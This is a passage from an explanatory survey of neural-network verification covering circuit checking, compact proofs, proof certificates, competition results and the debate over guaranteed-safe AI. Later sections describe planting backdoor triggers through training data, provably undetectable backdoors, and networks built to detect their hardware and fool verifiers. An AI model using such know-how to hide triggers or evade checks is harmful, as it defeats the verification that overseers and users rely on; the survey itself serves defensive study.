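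Hadad and colleagues also prove that adding a component never breaks a circuit under three conditions: the circuit must satisfy both guarantees, the region for replacement values must include the region for inputs, and any values that neurons take on different inputs must also be able to occur together on the same input. Removing components one at a time then gives a subset-minimal circuit. The loan network meets the last condition, since h₁ and h₂ depend on different features. The network with three identical units doesn't, because h₂ = 0 and h₃ = 1 never occur together. Deep networks will rarely meet it either, since the values in each layer determine those in the next.

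When the conditions hold, circuits obey the same duality as sufficient reasons. A blocking set is a set of components that every faithful circuit must overlap, and the smallest faithful circuits are the smallest hitting sets of the blocking sets, meaning the smallest sets that overlap every one of them. Hadad and colleagues list only the blocking sets with up to three components, which gives a lower bound on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, the circuit they had found by removing components matched this bound, so no smaller one exists.

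### Circuits that change with the examples

The circuit that researchers find also depends on the examples they use. If they swap a few photographs of crocodiles for others, the circuit they find for crocodiles may change. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address this with a statistical method that needs no verifier. They run an existing circuit-finding program 1,000 times, each time after deleting a random part of the full dataset. They include a component in the final circuit only if it appears in nearly all of the runs.

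The method only has to run the network, so it works on much larger models than a verifier can handle, including GPT-2 Small, an early language model. On a task of completing a range of years, the certified circuit contained 1% of the model's connections, compared with 4% for the uncertified one. Both had perfect accuracy.

The stated guarantee is that the certified circuit stays exactly the same if up to r examples change, where

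r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

Here p is the probability of deleting each example, and τ is the share of runs in which a component must appear. The default settings for images, p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, give r = 1. But the guarantee as stated is too strong. Suppose a program includes a neuron whenever at least one of six particular images survives the deletion. This happens in 95.3% of runs, so the neuron enters the circuit. If we remove one of the six images from the dataset, the share falls to 92.2%, below τ, and the neuron drops out. The formula ensures only that a certified component still appears in more than half of the runs.

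Even with that correction, stability does not guarantee faithfulness, since a program could make the same mistake on every version of the dataset. Anani and colleagues report that their image circuits were more accurate than the full ResNet-101 network, scoring 94% against the network's 7% on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are difficult for classifiers. However, they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that assigned every image to that class would have scored 100%. The large gap suggests that the circuits favour their own class, and it is not evidence that they reproduce what the network does.

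### Using a mechanism to shorten a proof

An explanation of how a network works can also make proofs about it shorter. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 of these models, with an average accuracy of 99.92%, and tried to prove lower bounds on each model's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible sequences.

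Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from the model's weights and a mathematical argument that this number cannot exceed the model's true accuracy. The first part is much longer, so the researchers measure a proof's length by how many arithmetic operations the program performs. The simplest program runs the model on every sequence.

To find shorter proofs, they first worked out how the models operate. A model pays more attention to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies the attention by about 3.4. The model then copies the number it attends to most, and the order of the numbers hardly matters.

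Even part of this knowledge shortens the proof considerably. Gross and colleagues proved that if a model is right on certain simple sequences, it is also right on mixtures of them. The simple sequences contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. To cover (10, 3, 25, 7), the program checks sequences such as (10, 10, 25, 7) and (3, 3, 25, 7). Still shorter proofs use the whole mechanism and replace parts of the model with simpler approximations, allowing for the largest possible error in each.

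| Proof | Operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Check only the simple sequences | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also use the attention pattern | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder bounds on sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last two rows differ because the program handles sums differently. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, y and −y, where y is between 0 and 1. The total is always 0, but if we minimize each part separately, we get 0 and −1, so we can conclude only that the total is at least −1. The better method first moves the shared variation into one of the parts, where it cancels out.

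The researchers tried 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for models that matched the claimed mechanism more closely. A proof can therefore serve as a test of an explanation, since details that the explanation gets wrong or leaves out weaken the guarantee.

Later studies applied this test to other small models. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add two numbers a and b modulo 59, the way a clock adds hours modulo 12. Earlier researchers had described what goes into and comes out of the layer of ReLU units, but had checked its behaviour only by trying every input. Yip and colleagues found that the units together approximate an integral:

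$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\left[\cos\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\varphi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(k(a+b-c))$$

Here c is a possible answer and k is one of a few frequencies that the network uses. The right-hand side is greatest when c is the correct sum, so adding up the results for several frequencies picks out the right answer. Each unit contributes one thin rectangle to the area under the curve, so bounding the error is a standard problem in numerical integration. This takes a number of steps that grows only in proportion to the number of weights, and it doesn't require running the network on every pair of inputs. The same pattern appeared in another 150 networks.

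*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses compact proofs to choose between its own explanation of a family of networks and an earlier explanation. It converts both into proofs, then compares how long the proofs are and how much accuracy they guarantee. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) instead proposes a list of axioms that a good explanation should satisfy, and applies them to a network that adds numbers modulo 113.

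### Whether interpretability can make verification scale

Supporters of compact proofs hope that understanding a large model would make it possible to prove things about it that ordinary verifiers cannot. Their best evidence is that checking only the simple sequences took about four million times fewer operations than checking every sequence, and still guaranteed 95% accuracy. The advantage grows with longer sequences, because each extra number multiplies the work of the exhaustive proof by more than 64, while the work of the shorter proof grows only with the square of the length.

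The same experiments also provide the strongest evidence on the other side. A model's attention depends on a product of several matrices, and a simple approximation of the product has only a small error. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combine, the total error was so large that the proof guaranteed nothing. In another part of the model, a standard approximation reduced the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003%, although a more careful bound raised it to 63% with about the same amount of computation. The models have only one layer, and errors have more chances to build up in deeper ones. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small in practice.

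Layers of ReLU units also complicate proofs because they prevent the linear layers on either side from being merged into one. Yip and colleagues overcame this problem for a single layer with an unusually regular pattern, but nobody has found a comparable solution for a whole language model.

The results of Adolfi and colleagues are sometimes relevant here, but they concern how hard it is to find a circuit. A researcher who finds a mechanism through insight or luck can use it in a proof even if the general search problem is hard. A more basic limit is that, unless NP = coNP, some safe networks have no short safety proof. It is unknown whether the networks people train are among them.

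Hadad and colleagues expect their method to check circuits in larger models as verifiers improve, which is a reasonable hope. But this wouldn't show that circuits help verifiers scale, because the method needs a verifier that can already handle the whole network. A compact proof avoids that requirement by using the mechanism to reduce the number of cases to check.

To limit the build-up of errors, Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with heuristic arguments, which treat errors as unrelated unless there is a known reason for them to reinforce each other. The resulting estimates could be much closer to a model's true accuracy, but they would no longer be guarantees, and an attacker might find inputs on which the errors do reinforce each other.

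## What the results mean for certifying a network

Certifying a network means vouching that an installed system has a property people care about. A verifier proves only that, in exact arithmetic, no input satisfying a constraint P gives an output satisfying a constraint Q. Anyone who certifies a network based on that proof also assumes that the verifier has no bugs, that the computer's rounding errors don't invalidate the result, and that P and Q capture the property. For the largest networks, such a proof is usually unavailable.

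### Proofs that a second program can check

An auditor can confirm a violation by running the network once on the input the verifier found, but has no such check for a verdict of "safe". The auditor then has to trust the verifier, which is a complicated program written for speed, and bugs are common. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. One of the eight had 955 such failures, partly because of a last-minute bug.

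*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes verifying a mature verifier directly as close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can output a proof that a much simpler program can check. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) introduced a way to do this for verifiers that combine linear programming with case splits, and implemented it in Marabou.

Suppose the claim is that the bank never approves an applicant whose four scores add up to at most 1.4. Neither pair of scores can then exceed 1.4, so h₁ and h₂ are each at most 0.4. This does not settle the matter, because 0.4 + 0.4 is above the threshold of 1/2, so the verifier splits on h₁:

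- If h₁ is inactive, the output equals h₂, which is at most 0.4.
- If h₁ is active, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, so x₃ + x₄ is at most 0.4 and h₂ must be inactive. The output is then x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is at most 0.4.

The proof consists of this tree of cases and, for each final case, a list of multipliers, one per linear constraint, that make the weighted sum of the constraints an obvious contradiction. In the second case, approval requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.5 and the claim allows at most 1.4, so adding the constraints gives 1.5 ≤ 1.4. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict one another. The step "h₂ must be inactive" is a lemma, a bound that the verifier deduced along the way, and it needs its own multipliers. The checker confirms that each split covers both possibilities, then computes the weighted sums.

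These proofs get long because the verifier records every lemma it learns, including those it never uses. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that works backwards from each contradiction and deletes the lemmas that did not contribute to it. The table shows the number of lists of multipliers in an average proof and the times for the shortened version.

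| Networks | ReLU units | Original proof | Shortened proof | Time to verify | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot navigation | 32 | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.6 s | 0.1 s |
| Sentence classification | 128 | 55,067 | 10,119 | 15 s | 1 s |
| Control certificates | 65–198 | 163,592 | 51,284 | 93 s | 3 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 302,021 | 52,890 | 295 s | 8 s |
| Handwritten digits | 1,750 | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,583 s | 266 s |

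The averages include only queries that every version of the program solved, so they leave out the hardest ones. The original program ran out of its 16 gigabytes of memory on 57 of 180 queries about the aircraft networks. Deleting unused lemmas during the run prevented all of these failures, but 29 queries still timed out after five hours. The best competition tools, which didn't write proofs, answered all 186 of their queries about the same networks in under two minutes each. Those tools had graphics processors, while Isac and colleagues used a single ordinary processor, so proof-writing explains only part of the gap.

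The checker needs to be trustworthy too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors can affect it as well. An early replacement, described in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), was about 150 times slower. According to *PICID* (2025), only one formally verified checker exists for these proofs, and it is limited to small networks because it cannot handle some basic optimisations that verifiers use. *PICID* instead produces proofs in Alethe, a standard format that existing checkers can read.

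Exact arithmetic need not be slow. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that a checker using exact fractions can test a list of multipliers in time proportional to the size of the constraints. *TorchLean* (2026) goes further and states each property as a theorem in Lean, a general proof assistant, which then checks the results found by outside solvers.

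The number of cases is harder to reduce. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes proving the property for a smaller network that stands in for the original, which should make the proofs much shorter. But unless NP = coNP, no method can give every safe network a short proof.

### What the competition tools can verify

The verification competition has run every year since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025 and that the main track had 16 sets of queries. In 2026, the main track had 24 sets with 3,373 queries, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 (94%).

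Solved queries include violations as well as proofs of safety. Of the 3,164 answers, 1,982 were "safe" and 1,182 were violations. Almost a third of the queries came from one set of tiny networks for classifying sentences, so the total depends heavily on that set. The table shows the winner's results on six of the sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Queries | Safe | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
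| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Traffic signs, with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Photographs in 200 classes | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Random logical formulas | 100–35,000 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The last row uses the kind of network used to prove that verification is NP-hard. Each network encodes a 3-SAT formula with up to 100 variables, and four of the tools solved all 100 queries. Formulas of this size are too small for worst-case hardness to matter much.

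The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters. Some of its 18 queries let only one pixel vary, so they left most of the network's behaviour untested. The networks most similar to a language model were two small vision transformers, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their queries let each colour value change by 1/255, the smallest possible step in an ordinary image file. There were 290 queries about VGG-16, the transformers and an object detector, and the competition totals imply that α,β-CROWN proved 207 of them safe and found no violations.

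Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the larger transformer. Parameter counts are a crude measure of difficulty, since a query that leaves most units always active or always inactive can be easy to verify even on a big network. But the competition scaled to its largest network partly by using narrow queries, and useful queries about a language model tend to cover a vast range of prompts.

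The competition also does not check "safe" answers, and accepts each one unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, searches for violations by sampling and optimisation, and sometimes answers "safe" if it finds none. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers credited SobolBox with 204 correct "safe" answers and penalised it for only two errors. A tool that guesses well can therefore score well on easy networks without proving anything. Ladner and colleagues say a longer-term goal is to require proofs.

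### The network that actually runs

Most verifiers model a network using exact real numbers, but computers round the results of their calculations. To see how much this can matter, suppose we add two hidden units to the loan network that each always output 2²⁶ (67,108,864), with weights 1 and −1 in the final sum. In exact arithmetic they cancel, so every proof about the original network still holds.

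In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, the representable numbers just above 2²⁶ are 8 apart. The bank's original output is at most 2, so adding it to 2²⁶ gives a sum that rounds back to 2²⁶. If the computer adds the terms in the order (h₁ + h₂ + 2²⁶) − 2²⁶, the result is always 0 and the bank refuses every applicant. If the computer cancels the two constants first, the bank approves (1, 1, 1, 1) as before.

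Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity turned this kind of discrepancy into an attack in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025). They built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its additions, and change their behavior in response. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Some of these verifiers allow for rounding in their own calculations, but this guarantees only that they correctly bound the output under exact arithmetic, which differs from the output of the installed network.

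The competition organisers have faced a milder form of the problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that broke a constraint by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both answers would count as correct. In 2026 they required a counterexample's input to satisfy the constraints exactly and computed its output with one fixed version of a standard program. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on how a particular program does the arithmetic.

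One remedy is to prove that the output clears the threshold by more than the worst possible rounding error. This is practical when all the numbers in the network are moderate in size, but it fails for the network with the two huge constants, whose rounding error is as large as its output. A certificate should therefore specify the software, hardware and number format it covers, because changing any of them can invalidate the proof even if the weights stay the same.

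### What a specification can express

A property must be written as constraints on numbers before a verifier can check it. Robustness and many engineering requirements are easy to write this way. The 2026 competition included queries about whether a predicted power-grid schedule stays within physical limits and whether a drone's controller keeps it stable. A new version of the competition's specification language can also describe several networks, or several runs of one network, which properties like monotonicity require.

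Even a precise specification may depend on a model of the world. In the drone queries, a small ReLU network stands in for the physics of flight. In another set of queries, an image generator stands in for a camera, and the verifier checks whether its pictures show a vehicle at the requested distance. If either model is wrong, a proof about it may not hold for a real drone or camera.

The gap is wider for language. The sentence classifiers in the competition are meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, or when a medical question might lead a chatbot to give harmful advice. To create the queries, researchers rewrote each sentence in several ways that should preserve its meaning. A language model turned every version into a list of 30 numbers, and the researchers drew the smallest box containing all the lists. The verifier then had to decide whether the classifier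 gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

Some points in the box may correspond to no sentence, and some paraphrases may fall outside it. More importantly, a proof would establish only that a small classifier recognises certain questions, not that the chatbot then answers them truthfully.

There is no agreed specification for honesty or harmlessness. Writing "the model never lies" as a constraint would require defining, in terms of the network's inputs and internal values, what its sentences mean and which statements it represents as true. Harm usually depends on what a reader does with an answer, which is outside the network. Developers can train a second network to label answers as harmful and prove that the first never produces an answer with that label, but the proof doesn't rule out harmful answers that the second network fails to label.

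### Properties that are harder to verify than robustness

Some properties have exact definitions but do not reduce to a single verification query. Wurm classified several that matter for security. (Π₂ᵖ is again Σ₂ᵖ with "yes" and "no" swapped.)

| Property | Question | Complexity for ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | Is the output the same whatever the secret features are? | coNP-complete |
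| Identifiability of inputs | Do all inputs with an output in a given range lie within δ of one another? | coNP-complete |
| Similar treatment of two groups | Does every input from either group have a counterpart in the other with nearly the same output? | In Π₂ᵖ |
| Repair | Can new values for at most k weights, from a finite list, make the network safe? | In Σ₂ᵖ |
| Backdoor trigger | Can some pattern of values in a given patch force a chosen class on every input? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
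| Parameter faults | Can small errors in the stored weights lead to a forbidden output? | ∃ℝ-complete |

Wurm considers exact non-interference too strict for trained networks, because even a tiny dependence on a secret feature violates it. He suggests comparing two groups instead, which appears to be computationally harder. A simpler relaxation, which lets changes to an individual's secret features move the output by at most δ, stays in coNP because one pair of inputs that breaks the limit is still a short proof of failure.

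Someone who controls part of a network's training data can plant a backdoor, so that the network behaves normally unless an input contains a particular trigger. For example, a small patch of coloured pixels might make the network report a speed-limit sign, whatever else is in the image.

A trigger that always works is a sufficient reason whose values the attacker chooses. If the patch consists of the bank's features 1 and 2, the values (1, 1) force approval, so {1, 2} is a sufficient reason for approving any applicant who has those values. If the patch consists of features 1 and 3, no values force approval, but (0, 0) forces refusal. Finding a trigger means choosing values for the features in the patch, whereas finding a short sufficient reason means choosing which features of a given input to fix. Both searches require checking every possible value of the remaining features.

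Wurm's hardness proof uses the network that counts how many clauses of a formula are true. The patch covers some of the variables, and the target class is "not every clause is true". For the formula (a or b) and (a or not b), with a in the patch, setting a = 0 is a trigger because no value of b then makes both clauses true. In general, it is Σ₂ᵖ-complete to decide whether the patch variables can be set so that the formula is false for every setting of the other variables.

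No scanner can therefore always detect triggers with polynomially many verifier calls, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Small patches are an exception, since a scanner can try every pattern. A patch of nine black-or-white pixels has only 512 patterns, but with 256 shades of grey it has about 4.7 × 10²¹. Each check must also cover every image that could surround the patch, not just a small neighbourhood of one image.

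Practical scanners often let the trigger take any real value so that they can search by gradient descent. Wurm shows that this can change whether a trigger exists. In the clause-counting network, the value 1/2 makes a variable and its negation both count as false. Even for the trivial formula (a or not a), 1/2 is therefore a trigger, although 0 and 1 are not. Wurm suggests this may be why scanners sometimes report triggers that nobody planted, but he has not tested the idea on trained networks.

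The formal question also differs from the practical one in two ways. First, a "yes" does not always mean there is an attack. The bank approves everyone with x₁ = x₂ = 1 because that is its policy, and any patch that covers most of an image will usually determine the class. Second, a network that gets a "no" can still have a trigger that works on 99% of inputs, which would be enough for most attackers. For the second problem, Wurm cites a procedure by Pham and Sun that certifies that no trigger of a given shape exceeds a given success rate. However, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient method.

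Radiation, deliberate attacks and imprecise analogue hardware can all change a network's stored weights after certification. To account for these changes, verification has to cover every set of weights within given intervals. That problem is hard even for linear networks, because unknown weights are multiplied together. Unless ∃ℝ = NP, the usual translation into a mixed-integer linear program therefore cannot work without a huge increase in size.

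Flipped bits are easier in one respect because there are finitely many possible flips. A short proof of failure can list the flipped bits along with the active units, so the problem stays in NP. Checking the flips one at a time still takes a lot of computation, since VGG-16 has 4.4 billion possible single-bit errors at 32 bits per parameter. Wurm notes that engineers currently protect stored weights with redundancy and error-correcting codes instead.

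### Building networks that are easier to verify

Hardness results cover every network of a given type, but a developer only has to verify the one they chose to build. They can look for a design that performs well and is also easy to verify. Soltanalian proved that random noise in the weights is not enough to guarantee that a network is easy to verify, so the developer has to aim for that property during training.

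Certified training changes the training objective. For each example, a fast program computes an upper bound on the network's error under small changes to the input, and training reduces this bound along with the ordinary error. The resulting networks tend to have units whose ranges are easy to bound. For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six such image classifiers with a state-of-the-art method and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows four of them.

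| Dataset, network and allowed change per pixel | Correct | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard, 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary networks get more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images right, so the guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy, especially when it covers larger changes. Widening the network made it more accurate but reduced the share of images with a proof. Most of that drop could be due to the verifier, since timeouts more than doubled.

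Two networks with identical behaviour can also need very different amounts of work to verify. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, rewrites a network into an equivalent one that is harder to verify. It replaces units that are always active or always inactive with undecided units, which can be either. The best two tools in the competition still solved all 120 of its queries. A developer who wants a certificate has reason to remove as many undecided units as possible.

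Another option is to leave the large network unverified and put a small program, often called a gatekeeper, between it and the world. The gatekeeper checks each action the network proposes, allows those that pass, and substitutes a safe default for those that fail. The proof then has to cover only the gatekeeper and the default, however large the network is.

Formal verification works well when a simple rule separates safe actions from unsafe ones. One set of competition queries involved small networks that act as safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables. The verifier had to prove that a system starting in a state marked safe can never leave the safe region. Of the 12 networks, α,β-CROWN proved six correct and found violations in the other six.

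The evidence for language is less encouraging. One proposed use of verified sentence classifiers is to filter the inputs to larger language systems. But in 662 of the 1,080 boxes of paraphrases, the verifier found a point that the classifier got wrong. Some of those points may not correspond to any real sentence, so this proportion is not an error rate. Still, the classifiers are far from certified, even though they have only 128 hidden units.

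### The debate over guaranteed safety

Some researchers want to base AI safety in general on proofs of this kind. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that every high-stakes system should come with a mathematical model of the world it acts in, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be a bound on the probability of harm and doesn't have to rule harm out.

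Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make a stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems*, whose subtitle calls such systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They do not expect anyone to prove a giant neural network safe as it stands. They suggest, among other things, that AI systems could extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, with a proof that the code meets its specification. People would run the code only if a simple checker confirmed the proof, so they would not have to trust or understand the AI that wrote it.

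A good answer to the complexity results is to look for one useful system that has a short proof and discard the rest, which NP-hardness does not prevent. The results do not show whether such a system can match the abilities of the networks it would replace. Image classifiers chosen this way are still much less accurate.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the approach with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. Its original plan was to build tools for writing world models and specifications, and to use advanced AI to produce gatekeepers for specific applications such as energy networks. Power grids are a favourable case because engineers already have good models of them and broadly agree on what counts as a failure.

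Andrew Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that formal verification cannot deliver what its strongest advocates promise. A proof is about symbols, so it applies to the physical world only as far as the model of that world is accurate. The threats that people worry about most involve human bodies, minds and societies, and no existing model of these is accurate enough. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the current state of the world well enough to use it.

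One of Dickson's examples is a machine that makes DNA. A realistic goal is to prove that it never produces a sequence on a list of known pathogens, but proving that it never produces anything harmful would require predicting what an arbitrary sequence does inside a human body.

Advocates can reply that a model need not be accurate in every detail if it errs on the side of caution. A gatekeeper for the DNA machine could allow only sequences that experts have already approved. This would give a real guarantee, but it would block every harmless new sequence. The trade-off would be much worse for a general-purpose assistant, which is useful because it gives answers that nobody approved in advance. The case for guaranteed safety is therefore strongest for systems with narrow tasks and well-understood surroundings. Neither Dalrymple and colleagues nor Tegmark and Omohundro specify harmlessness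 for open-ended conversation.

### Whether AI-written proofs change the balance

In 2026, AI systems wrote very large machine-checked proofs in mathematics. This supports a central premise of Tegmark and Omohundro's argument, that machines will find proofs too long or difficult for people, and that people can rely on those proofs by running a checker. Dickson predicted in 2024 that advances in AI would not make the approach workable in time, but mainly because he thought the obstacles were modelling and measurement. Better proof search does not remove those obstacles. There is also no agreement on what harmlessness means, whereas mathematicians agree on what a theorem means before anyone looks for a proof.

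When a property has an exact specification but no known proof, whether a capable AI can help depends on why the proof is missing. If a short proof exists but takes insight to find, as with the compact proofs of small transformers, a capable AI might find it. If even the shortest proof is astronomically long, no amount of intelligence will help. Nobody knows which case applies to large trained networks.

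AI has already made verifiers easier to write. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months using the coding agent Claude Code. It came second in the 2026 competition, solving 3,108 queries with no incorrect answers in the main track. That was 56 fewer than the winner, α,β-CROWN, and over 400 more than the tool in third place. Vibecheck mostly combines known methods, and its results are close to the winner's on most sets of queries. It is evidence that AI can reproduce years of specialist engineering, but not yet that AI can verify much larger networks.

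The competition did not require proofs, so trusting Vibecheck's 1,947 "safe" answers means trusting code that an AI wrote. If each answer came with a proof, a trustworthy checker could confirm it regardless of who or what wrote the verifier.
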